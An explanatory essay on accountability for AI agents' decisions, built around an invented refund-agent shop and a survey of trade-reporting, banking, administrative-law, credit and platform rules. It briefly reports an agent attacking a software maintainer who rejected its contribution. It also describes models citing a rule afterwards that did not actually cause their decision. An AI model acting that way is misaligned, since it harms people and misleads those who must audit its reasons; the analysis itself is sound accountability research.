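# Accountability for decisions made by AI systems: rules, responsible parties, enforced limits and remedy

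## What does it mean to hold someone to account for a decision made by an AI system?

Someone is accountable when they must explain and justify their actions to someone else, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Ministers owe such explanations to parliaments, companies to regulators and employees to managers. AI systems complicate this because they now make or carry out decisions that used to belong to people in identifiable posts. Banks use them to decide on loans, and parole boards use them to estimate who will offend again. In 2025 and 2026, businesses also let them act directly, by sending payments or changing records. A person harmed by such a decision will want to know which rule it was based on, who answers for it and how to get it corrected.

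### A shop with a refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that chooses a series of actions and carries them out by calling tools, which are functions in other software. The shop's agent has three tools, which look up an order, write to the customer and pay money back to a card. When a customer reports a broken kettle, the agent looks up the order, checks the date, and pays or declines the refund. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the company that built the agent is the developer.

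The agent works under three rules:

- R1: refund only within 30 days of purchase.
- R2: more than £200 to one customer in a day needs a manager's approval.
- R3: no more than £1,000 paid out a day in total.

A rule is any law, policy or instruction that a decision has to satisfy. A limit is a rule that sets a constraint the system must not cross, such as the £1,000 ceiling in R3. Checking a refund against R1 requires only two dates, but R2 and R3 also depend on what the agent has already done that day. Suppose a customer gets £120 back in the morning and asks for another £90 in the afternoon. Neither sum exceeds £200, but together they come to £210, so the second payment needs a manager's approval. If the shop has already refunded £940 that day across all its customers, the £90 would bring the total to £1,030, and R3 forbids it even if the manager agrees.

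### Actor, forum, consequences

Scholars use the word "accountability" loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. Most writing on AI accountability nevertheless starts from one definition, which Bovens developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an organisation. Courts, audit offices, parliaments, superiors and journalists can serve as forums, and one actor may face several. The refund shop might have to answer to the customer, a consumer regulator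 and its own owners about different things.

Giving an account has three stages. Suppose the agent refuses a refund on day 29. In the information stage, the shop has to tell the forum what happened and why, including the purchase date, the rule and the steps the agent took. A press release would not be enough, because the shop must be obliged to give the account, and to give it to a particular forum. In the debate stage, the forum can ask for more, such as whether the agent counted from the order or from an earlier payment. In the third stage, the forum passes judgement, which may be favourable, and consequences may follow.

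Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them separates a real account from information that someone volunteers. He prefers the word to "sanctions" because it covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but still get people redress. Consequences also include bad publicity and a veto by which the forum blocks or amends a decision. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, says that there is no accountability without sanction. He gives the example of Magna Carta, which let four of twenty-five elected barons take a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by military force if he gave none. Kun also mentions a narrower view, from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, that the only sanction proper to accountability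 is the one for refusing to answer or answering badly. On that view, a shop that fully admits it broke R1 has done its duty, and whatever the customer gets afterwards is separate from accountability. That seems inadequate for a customer who is £90 short.

Bovens describes arrangements that already work. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, considers actors who deny owing anyone an explanation, such as a manufacturer that refuses to tell a citizens' group what it releases into the local water because no law obliges it to. The refusal can't mean that the manufacturer is not accountable, because then nobody could ever defy accountability. Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice that may be only half formed, and that forums help to form by demanding answers. She considered accountability for algorithmic decisions to be half formed, mainly because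 there were no agreed norms for designing and using the systems.

An actor may also answer fully to one forum and hardly at all to another. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which accounts well to the governments that authorise it and poorly to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders and critics talk past each other because they have different forums in mind. The refund shop could easily end up in the same position, with daily reports for the owners and no answers for customers.

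Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is a quality of officials or firms that are open, fair and willing to take responsibility. The mechanism is an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account after the fact. American writers tend to mean the virtue, while British, Australian, Canadian and continental European writers tend to mean the mechanism. Bovens finds the virtue very hard to define because its standards vary with role, period and politics. A shop with a friendly chat window and a page about its values may have the virtue, or appear to, even if no customer can make it answer for a refusal. An unfriendly shop can still be subject to the mechanism if a strict regulator oversees it. The mechanism is the more useful idea for decisions by AI systems because an outsider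 can check whether it exists.

### Four neighbouring ideas

Responsibility links a person to a task or an outcome. Suppose an employee typed 300 instead of 30 when setting up R1. The employee is responsible for the wrong refunds, but the head of customer service, who had no part in the setup, has to explain them to the owners. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be accountable without first being responsible. Lechterman contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that responsibility is sufficient but not necessary for demanding an account, because people also answer for their subordinates, pets and machines. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, add that a party may be accountable because of its wealth, rank or ability to explain. The choice between these views matters for AI because only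 the looser one allows a shop to be accountable for a refund that no person there chose to make.

Liability is a narrower, legal concept. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of principles for AI, uses "liability" for adverse legal implications of what a person or organisation did or failed to do. If a court orders the shop to repay a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, it has found the shop liable. The shop could settle the claim without explaining anything. A manager, on the other hand, may have to explain to the owners why payments reached £1,100 in a day, although no law forbids generous payments.

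If the shop posts R1, R2 and R3 on its website with monthly refund totals, it provides some transparency. Anyone can read the page, but nobody has to answer questions about it. For this reason, Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability but not as accountability itself. Cranefield and Oren summarise a finer scale by Jonathan Fox, in which an institution that only publishes existing information offers opaque transparency. Accountability is soft when outsiders can demand explanations, and hard when they can also obtain sanctions or compensation.

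The term "traceability" comes from logistics, where it means the ability to follow goods through every operation on them (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, 2022). The shop has traceability if an auditor can start from one £90 payment and work back to the order, the version of the agent and the manager who approved it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a security control from NIST, the American standards institute, that requires a security-relevant action to be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it happened. It argues that official definitions like this one already reach towards justification, although nothing in the record settles whether the action was justified. An auditor can establish from the shop's log that the manager clicked "approve", but not whether she had a good reason, which is for her to explain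 and the forum to judge.

### Who gives the account

An AI agent can supply much of what goes into an account. The refund agent can log each tool call, cite R1, write out reasons and reply to follow-up questions, though whether those reasons actually produced the decision is a separate and harder question. Johnson (2022) argued that algorithms could not be the actor in Bovens's sense, because they have no beliefs or obligations and cannot explain themselves, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Agents built on language models now do respond to interrogation, but the points about obligation and consequences have held up better. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, observe that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. They compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because institutions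 confer that status on those they expect to be able to fill the role. So the shop, or a named person in it, has to give the account, using whatever the agent has recorded.

There is a practical reason to hold people, rather than the system, to account. Cooper and colleagues describe the computer as a scapegoat that draws blame away from the people who built or bought it. The temptation to blame the system is probably growing, since *Follow the Norm* (2026) reports that users increasingly treat humanlike systems as accountable persons. A customer who is told "the system declined it" learns something about the cause but has nobody to question.

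Several authors dispute this conclusion. Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an AI system cannot be responsible, because it lacks intentions, but can still be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. It is doubtful that this is a sanction in Bovens's sense, because if the shop deletes its refund agent, the loss falls on the shop. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider the stronger case of an agent that earns the money for its own server costs and keeps running after its owner's death. They suggest that courts could seize such an agent's capital or software, just as maritime law lets a court arrest and sell a ship when its owners stay out of reach. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to place legal duties on AI agents without giving them any rights.

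Critics reply that personhood for today's systems would weaken accountability. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) asks which copy of a model would be the person if a company ran hundreds, and points out that an AI person without assets could not pay a judgment. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports the fear of a "legal black hole" that would absorb human duties and that no court could punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes that every obligation attach to a legal person, and that an agent that has lost its principal also lose its authority to act. The paper leaves open whether the law should one day recognise such agents.

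Cranefield and Oren want something more modest, software agents that take part in accountability by planning for it, keeping records and giving accounts to people and to each other. In their invented earthquake-relief scenario, a human operator questions a delivery robot about a delay and then changes the rule the robot cited. The scenario is written to show robots giving accounts, but when some drones later break down, a supervisor traces the failure to that same operator, who had cut maintenance without consulting a technician.

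The dispute over personhood therefore matters most when, unlike in the case of the refund shop, no owner can be found. Nguyen and colleagues examine one such incident, in which an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the agent's operator.

### Four requirements

For a customer's complaint about the refund agent to go through every stage of Bovens's accountability relationship, the shop must already have four things in place.

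| Requirement | In the refund case | What it serves in Bovens's relationship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each decision carries its governing rule, by name and version | The refusal of the £90 cites R3 as it stood that day | The duty to explain and justify; the standard for judgement |
| Each decision has a responsible party | A named manager answers for the agent's refunds | The actor, and someone on whom consequences can fall |
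| Something enforces limits before the agent crosses them | The payment tool stops working at £1,000 | Judgement and veto, moved ahead of the act |
| Someone can reconstruct a wrong decision and put it right | The shop can replay the refusal and pay what it owes | Information, questions and consequences |

Bovens's short definition does not mention standards. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes them one of five elements of accountability, along with actor, forum, process and implications, and holds that the relation exists only when all five are present. Johnson's example of a collapsed bridge shows why standards are needed. Investigators who find a broken beam ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designer specified the wrong size, the builders installed it wrongly or someone let too much weight onto the bridge, and each question depends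 on a norm for a different party. The version of a standard matters as much as its name. If the shop cuts R1 from 30 days to 14 on 1 March, a refusal on the twentieth day after purchase is wrong on 28 February and right on 2 March. The forum cannot judge from any of this whether 14 days is fair, because, as Lechterman argues, accountability serves to verify compliance with norms that people have settled by other means.

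Of the requirements for accountability, the need for a responsible party is the one that institutions such as banks know best. It is also the one that AI agents make hardest to meet, because so many organisations contribute to a single action. Cranefield and Oren describe a simple tool from management practice, the RACI matrix, in which several people may be responsible for doing a piece of work but exactly one is accountable for it.

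Enforced limits are the hardest to count as accountability, because Bovens regards accountability as retrospective and a spending cap works in advance. One could fairly call R3 plain control. There are still two reasons to include enforced limits. First, Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences, and R2 gives the manager a veto, since she can ask why a customer should get £210 and refuse before the money leaves. Second, the threat of consequences prevents much misconduct among people, because they think ahead and want to keep their jobs. Cranefield and Oren expect rational software agents to behave similarly, but that presupposes that the designers gave the agent something a sanction could take away. Otherwise the threat affects only the shop, and something else, such as R3's cap, has to stop a payment of £1,001.

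Reconstructing a decision supports the information and debate stages, because a forum cannot question a decision if nobody kept a record of its inputs and steps. Remedy belongs to the consequences stage and includes more than punishment. Cranefield and Oren adopt four kinds of remedy from work on social accountability: redress, which gives people what they should have had; compensation; sanctions on those responsible; and guarantees against repetition. A customer whom the agent wrongly refused might get the £90 and compensation for her trouble, while the shop corrects the setting that caused the error. Kun's model of the process makes preventing repetition a separate step after the sanction, called "updates to AI agent", because he thinks the purpose of accountability is better conduct in future.

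## How do institutions already tie a decision to a rule and a named person?

Investment firms, banks, public authorities, lenders and online platforms must already attach a rule, a reason or a name to some of their decisions. Several of these duties are decades old and apply whether a person or software made the decision. Their history shows where the link between a decision and its rule or named person tends to fail.

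### Who decided this trade?

Investment firms in the EU and the UK must report each trade in shares, bonds and many derivatives to their regulator by the end of the next working day. Most of the report's 65 fields describe the trade itself, such as its price, time, buyer and seller. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm inside the firm that chose to buy or sell, and field 59 identifies the one that chose how to carry out the order, for instance on which exchange. Both fields come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU. According to its preamble, firms must identify these people and algorithms because they may be responsible for market abuse. A regulator who suspects insider dealing can then see which person or algorithm to investigate.

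Firms fill in field 57 only when they make the investment decision themselves, either trading for themselves or for a client who has left the choice of investments to them. This rule is in Article 8 of the regulation, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) prints in its handbook as *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Guidelines MiFID II transaction reporting* (2016) that field 57 stays empty if the client picks the share, even when the firm recommended it, because ESMA does not count advice as an investment decision.

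The firm identifies a person in the report with a code made of their nationality and a national identifier, such as a passport number. If the person has no such identifier, the code uses their date of birth and the first letters of their names, so ESMA's fictional American client Paul O'Connor becomes US19410304PAUL#OCONN. For an algorithm, the firm creates the identifier itself. It must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy that makes up the algorithm, whatever markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version and never reuse it for another. In ESMA's example, an algorithm with the identifier 4567EFZ carries out a purchase, and the firm enters 4567EFZ in field 59. If a portfolio manager had chosen the share, field 57 of the same report would hold her passport code.

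ESMA reads "algorithm" broadly here, as any system that automatically executes transactions without human intervention, so an AI agent that trades would need a code too. It is less clear when an agent has changed enough to need a new one. A firm usually knows when it has rewritten a trading strategy, but an agent may trade quite differently after its developer replaces the underlying language model or someone edits its written instructions, even if the firm's own software stays the same. The definition is not settled for ordinary trading software either, since ESMA wrote in a 2026 briefing for national regulators that what counts as an algorithm still needed clarifying.

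When several people make an investment decision together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria that it set beforehand. Article 9, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction*, applies the same test when a person and an algorithm share the work. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder for a firm to choose someone convenient to blame after a trade goes wrong. But firms set their own criteria, and some chose badly. The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch 74* reminded firms that they must identify whoever has primary responsibility. According to Financial Institutions News' *Market Watch considers transaction reporting issues* (2023), a summary of that issue, some firms had named senior managers who oversaw the trading but had little practical part in it. Naming a senior manager makes the report less useful for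 detecting insider dealing, even if it may look like more accountability, because a manager with forty traders would seem to have made all of their decisions.

The UK has rewritten the rules in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), a legal instrument made in July that takes effect on 3 April 2028. The two fields become 51 and 52, and the conditions for an algorithm's code stay the same. New guidance turns the warning about senior managers into an expectation that the named person have some practical involvement in the decisions. Under the new wording, where more than one "person or algorithm" takes an investment decision, the firm must determine "the person" with primary responsibility. Read literally, this would require a human name on every decision that a trader and an algorithm share. The rule on execution uses the same phrase but then mentions criteria for choosing "the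 person or algorithm", so the drafters probably didn't intend a new duty.

By contrast, another change will let some reports leave out who made a decision. Some firms, many of them foreign, trade on British exchanges without having to report to the FCA, so the exchange files the report for them. Exchanges have therefore had to collect personal data about decision makers they do not supervise. The FCA explains in *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) that this data is prone to error and that collecting it may be putting foreign firms off. From 2028 the exchange can enter the code NPEX, which means that a person made the decision but does not have to be identified. Algorithms must still be identified by their codes, so the FCA will be able to see from these reports which algorithm made a decision but not which person did. It plans to get names from the firm or through other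 authorities when it needs them, which will work only if the firm has kept them.

Cost drives much of this. The FCA estimates that firms spend £493 million a year on these reports, and it expects the reform, which cuts the fields from 65 to 52, to save them more than £100 million. The EU is moving more slowly. ESMA's *Streamlining financial transaction reporting* (2025) postponed changes to the existing reporting standard. ESMA (2026) then recommended replacing three overlapping reporting regimes with one in which firms report each trade once, which would require new legislation. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on the call for evidence* (2026) notes that ESMA has not yet considered which data the new template would contain, so it is not yet known whether fields 57 and 59 will remain. LSEG, which sells reporting services, gives the target date as the second half of 2031.

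Regulators check the reports partly by machine, rejecting those that fail set validation rules. Firms must also compare samples of the reports they sent with their own records, and cancel and replace any they find to be wrong. These checks can miss a great deal. The FCA fined the broker Sigma £1,087,300 because it submitted 924,584 incomplete or inaccurate reports, close to 100% of its total, over the five years to December 2023. According to the FCA's *Sigma Broking Limited* (2025), the formal notice of the fine, the firm had set up its reporting system incorrectly at the start and never corrected it. The FCA's monitoring picked up the problem, but the regulator raised it with the firm only in May 2023, more than four years into the period. Another broker, Infinox, learned from a third-party review that it had failed to report a large group of trades, but did not tell the FCA until the regulator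 noticed the gap in the data.

Firms sometimes fail to report even a simple reference number consistently. An exchange issues a code for each trade, which the firms on both sides should report. When the FCA sampled reports in the second quarter of 2025, the codes matched in 83% of cases, and a year later in 87%. The FCA found that a subset of firms caused most of the problem. It also warns in *Market Watch 81* that firms with poor records struggle to audit and correct old reports, which is a serious weakness in a system meant for reviewing past trades.

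A trade report lets a regulator find the person or algorithm behind a trade, but it doesn't contain the rule that governed the decision, so the regulator then has to work out whether the trade was lawful. An algorithm identified by a code such as 4567EFZ can't be questioned, so the firm has to answer for it with the help of other records. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to record who made and who approved each material change to the software, and to keep a kill switch that cancels its orders. If the refund shop copied only the trade report, each refund would carry the agent's version number, but a customer would still need to know which manager had approved that version and which rule it had followed.

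### A named manager for each part of a bank

After the financial crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or by pointing to collective decisions. Britain responded with the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. Before someone takes up one of the listed senior posts, the bank needs a regulator's approval and must submit a statement of what that person will be responsible for. Regulators also prescribe a list of responsibilities, such as the firm's defences against financial crime, and the bank must assign each one to a senior manager. A map of who is responsible for what shows whether any responsibility has been left unassigned.

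Under a legal duty of responsibility, the regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of an area if the bank breaks a regulatory requirement there. The regulator must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An early version of the law would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped this in 2016.

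The TSB case shows how regulators can hold a named person responsible for a software failure. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new IT platform built by another company in its banking group, and many customers lost access to their accounts. The bank's regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The regulator said he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB got proper assurance about the supplier's readiness, though he hadn't written the faulty system himself. A business that buys an AI agent from a developer is in much the same position as TSB, and could give someone there the same responsibility.

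The regime ties a person to an area rather than to a decision. The map doesn't list clerks, algorithms or loans, so a customer whom the bank wrongly refused can't use it to find out what happened. The regime also depends heavily on what counts as reasonable steps, which gives managers a motive to collect minutes and sign-offs that would look good in an investigation. Enforcement against individuals has been rare, which could mean that managers now take more care or that cases are hard to prove.

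A trade report should name the person who made the decision, while the bank's map names the person who is accountable for the desk. The firms that *Market Watch 74* described had confused the two. The refund shop needs to name both the employee who mistyped R1 and the head of customer service, who answers to the owners.

### Reasons fixed at the time of the decision

Public authorities often have to give reasons, and courts in the United States judge an agency's order on the reasons the agency gave for it. The principle comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. It based the refusal on rules it believed courts had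 set for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not support this. The Commission's lawyers offered better grounds for the same result, drawn from the agency's expertise. The Court would not consider them, because the Commission had not relied on them when it decided.

The principle stops officials from deciding first and finding a justification once somebody sues. It also keeps judges from making a choice that the law gave to the agency, because a court that supplied its own reason would in effect be making the decision. If an agency uses software and the record holds only a score and a refusal, a lawyer cannot fill the gap two years later by explaining what the software must have been doing.

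The principle protects the reasoning, and the outcome may not change. The Commission reconsidered the managers' case, reached the same result on new grounds, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The managers got a proper explanation but still lost their money. The process took four years, but the second decision gave later companies a standard to plan by, which the first had not.

Courts also have limited ability to tell whether an official's stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. The Secretary of Commerce had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the record suggested that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court called the explanation contrived and sent the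 decision back. The case was unusual in having such a full record of emails and memos. Judges normally accept a stated reason if the file supports it. This problem is worse with a language model, which can write a plausible reason for anything.

France has gone further for decisions that involve algorithms. Under a law of 2016, an individual decision that an authority bases on algorithmic processing must tell the person so. Anyone who asks must get the rules that define the processing and its main features, in a form that they can understand. A decree spells out what that covers:

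- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed, and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to this person
- the operations that it carried out

Under the third item, a student who did not get a grant can ask how the formula treated her income and address, so publishing the formula is not enough. Larger authorities must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online. Since July 2020, it has been possible to annul a fully automated decision that lacks the required notice.

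In 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled that an authority must have enough command of its algorithm to explain in detail how it reached a decision. The authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and validation, a limit that directly affects machine learning. The Council thus made the ability to name the rule a condition for using the system, a stricter position than the American one.

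The French duty has a large exception. Universities that rank applicants through Parcoursup, the national admissions platform, are exempt from the ordinary duty to disclose their local algorithms, because the legislature wanted to protect the secrecy of selection panels' deliberations. The Constitutional Council accepted this in 2020, on condition that each institution publish afterwards its criteria and the extent to which it used an algorithm. In all other cases, people receive the rules only if they ask for them, so the check depends on people knowing that they can ask.

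### Why the bank refused the loan

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, has entitled rejected applicants in the United States to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from a completed application to send its decision, along with the reasons or a notice of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones the lender actually used. The lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that scores applicants must give reasons that relate to factors it actually scored. The commentary also notes that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

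Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a loan mainly because she opened five credit accounts in the past year. Giving "insufficient score" as the reason would break the rule, but "too many recently opened accounts" would satisfy it. She could check that reason against her own records, dispute it if one account was not hers, or wait a year before applying again. The lender does not have to explain why new accounts predict default, or how much each one counted. This duty links the decision to a reason but not to the rule the lender applied, so she never learns which version of the model assessed her or where the lender had set the threshold.

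Complex models make this duty harder to meet, because a system that combines thousands of variables has no short list of reasons inside it. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of the regulation, stated that the duty applies in full whatever technology a lender uses, and that not understanding one's own model is no defence. Its 2023 circular dealt with the sample form that many lenders use, a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the nearest box if the real reason is not on the list, and it may not give a vague reason. If it cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough.

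The circulars are the Bureau's reading of the law, and it can withdraw them. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act and in Regulation B, so a lender using a complex model would have to give them even without the circulars. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed changing Regulation B's provisions on liability for policies with unequal effects, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not the notice of reasons.

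Regulators examine lenders for compliance and applicants can sue, but neither check reveals much about how the model reached a decision. An applicant can tell whether she has five new accounts, but not whether they caused the denial. Lenders that use complex models usually get the reasons they give for a denial from a second calculation, which estimates how much each variable lowered the score, and different methods can rank the same variables differently. A notice can therefore state specific, true facts about the applicant yet name the wrong cause.

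### A statement of reasons for every removal

The EU has extended the duty to give reasons to far more decisions. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a service that hosts users' content must send a statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility, stops payments for it or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automation in finding the content or deciding on it, and the ways to appeal. If the platform considers the content illegal, the statement must also cite the law. Otherwise it must cite a clause of the platform's own terms and explain why the content breaks it. Of the five practices, this one comes closest to naming a rule for every decision.

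Online platforms, apart from the smallest, must also send these statements to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci counted 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms in its first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. The database has since grown to billions of records. No court or ministry has issued reasons on this scale, and platforms can do it only because software fills in most of the forms.

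The records are numerous, but their quality is poor. Trujillo and his co-authors compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X, formerly Twitter, the worst. They also found that platforms only partly followed the database's structure, which itself did not fit some of what the platforms had to report. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design leaves platforms wide discretion over how much they reveal.

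Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied two months of statements and found that one of the most common reasons given was that the content fell outside the scope of the platform's service. A user who reads this learns almost nothing beyond what she already knew, that the platform did not want the post. In the same data, TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. X reported making all its decisions without automation, although most decisions across platforms were automated. TikTok may intervene far more often, or the two companies may count decisions differently, and the database cannot show which.

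All these findings come from the first months, when the companies were still building their reporting systems. From July 2025, the Commission aligned the database with common templates for platforms' transparency reports, which should reduce some of the inconsistency. But the public record still omits the removed post, so a researcher can count how often a platform cited its harassment rule but cannot judge whether it applied the rule correctly. Only the user, who knows what she wrote, can contest the decision, through the platform's complaint system, an outside dispute body or a court.

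### Naming a rule and applying it correctly

The five practices name different things, and none of them names both a rule and an individual for the same decision.

| Practice | Names a rule or reason? | Names a person? | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade reports | No | Yes, or gives an algorithm's code | Market regulators |
| Senior Managers regime | No | Yes, for an area of the firm | Financial regulators |
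| Reasons in administrative law | Yes | Not as a rule; the authority answers | Courts, if someone sues |
| Credit refusals | Reasons, but not the lender's rule | No, the lender answers | Applicants, regulators, courts |
| Platform statements | Yes, a law or a clause of the terms | No, the platform answers | Users, regulators, researchers |

In all these cases, the organisation must account for the decision, even where software made it, and somebody outside can demand more than it volunteered. The organisation also has to commit itself before it knows whether anyone will complain. The trade report is due the next day, the bank fills in its map before anything goes wrong, and an American agency cannot defend its decision in court with better reasons than it first gave. Early commitment is probably the feature most worth copying for AI agents, because it takes little effort when software does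 the recording and is almost impossible to recreate afterwards.

They also share the weakness that the organisation writes its own entry. The trading firm sets the criteria for primary responsibility, and the platform chooses the category. Vague entries accumulate when they take less effort than precise ones and still pass the automatic checks.

An entry can also be precise when the decision is wrong. Suppose the refund agent refuses a kettle on the ground that R1, in the version then in force, allows refunds only within 30 days. The citation is correct, but the customer bought the kettle 29 days ago and the agent used the date of an earlier order. Or the agent might have the right date but misread R1, counting from the day she browsed the shop instead of the day she paid. The first mistake is about the facts and the second about what the rule means, and neither shows up in the citation.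 A result can also be defensible when the ground given for it is wrong, as in the *Chenery* case, where the Securities and Exchange Commission first relied on the wrong ground.

A program can easily check that a decision names a rule, by confirming that the field isn't blank, that R1 exists and that the version was in force that day. To check that the agent applied R1 correctly, someone has to get the purchase date and the request date from a source other than the agent's own summary, then work out the answer again. For R1 this means subtracting one date from the other, but for a platform's rule against harassment, a person has to read the post, know something of the quarrel it came from, and make a judgment that the next reader may well disagree with.

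## Can an AI system truthfully say which rule it followed?

An auditor can confirm that a refusal agrees with R1, the shop's 30-day rule, by subtracting one date from another, but this doesn't show that the agent refused because of R1. If the rule runs as code, applying it both causes the decision and creates the record, so the system's account is true. If a language model decides, the rule it names may have caused the decision or may only be consistent with it, and the text alone doesn't show which. A reviewer can learn more by changing the rule and running the case again. Researchers have started to do this, with mixed and mostly discouraging results.

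### Three places to put R1

Suppose a customer asks for her money back 35 days after buying a kettle. Under R1, the shop should refuse.

The developer can write R1 as a line of code that compares the purchase date with the request date and refuses if they are more than 30 days apart. When a request comes 35 days after purchase, the program refuses it and stores "R1, version 2" in the same step. Nothing else can have caused the refusal, because the program decides by that comparison alone.

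Mistakes can still occur on either side of that line. An employee may have mistyped the number of days. If the customer writes that she bought the kettle "just after Easter", a language model has to turn that into a date, and the code will apply R1 correctly even if the date is wrong. *J-Miner* (2026) examines this division of labour in text classification, where a model identifies the concepts in a text and a fixed logical rule computes the verdict from them. One such rule rejects a positive verdict unless "bad" and "worse" are both absent. The rules were first applied to the original classifier's own concept values. When a model had to read the concepts from the text instead, the same rules gave the same decision in about 88% of cases.

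The developer can instead put R1 into the agent's written instructions. The agent then writes something like "bought 35 days ago, R1 allows 30, refund declined". That may well describe how the model reached the refusal. But the model was also trained on many shop policies, and 30 days is a common refund window, so it might have refused even without R1 in its instructions.

The remaining option is to have a model find the rule after the decision. Suppose the agent refuses because the customer has already claimed twice this year, which none of the shop's rules forbids. When the software then requests a ground for the refusal, the model cites R1. The citation is correct and R1 supports the refusal, but the agent did not refuse because of R1.

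It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model used rule R1 to reach its decision or only cited it afterwards. Having the model write its reasons before its verdict doesn't help much, since it can settle on an answer before it writes the reasons.

### Change the rule and run the case again

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation coherent and understandable, and from utility, which is whether it helps them achieve their goals. The after-the-fact citation of R1 is plausible and may even be useful to the customer, but it is unfaithful.

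The standard test is counterfactual. The tester changes or removes the cited rule, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the decision changes. In an invented example, the shop has 100 refusals that all cite R1, on requests made between day 31 and day 45. It reruns all 100 requests with three different changes, once through the program and once through an agent that has R1 in its instructions.

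| Change | Refusals that should become refunds | Program | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 allows 60 days | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| R1 deleted | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| R1 reworded, still 30 days | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A 60-day window covers all 100 customers, but the agent still refuses 40 of them, so the number in R1 made no difference to those 40 verdicts, whatever reason the agent gave. In the bottom row, which is a control, ten verdicts changed although the meaning of R1 had not. Perhaps ten of the 60 changes in the top row also came from the edit itself rather than its meaning, which leaves about 50 that R1 can explain. When the shop deletes R1, the agent still refuses 75 customers, probably because of a habit it learned in training.

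The shop would learn nothing from cutting R1 to 20 days, because every request is late under both versions. An unchanged verdict also doesn't always mean that the agent ignored R1. If the shop has already paid out its £1,000 for the day, R3 forbids the refund too, so the agent will refuse however R1 is changed. To test R1 in that case, the shop has to lift R3 as well.

### Verdicts that survive without their rule

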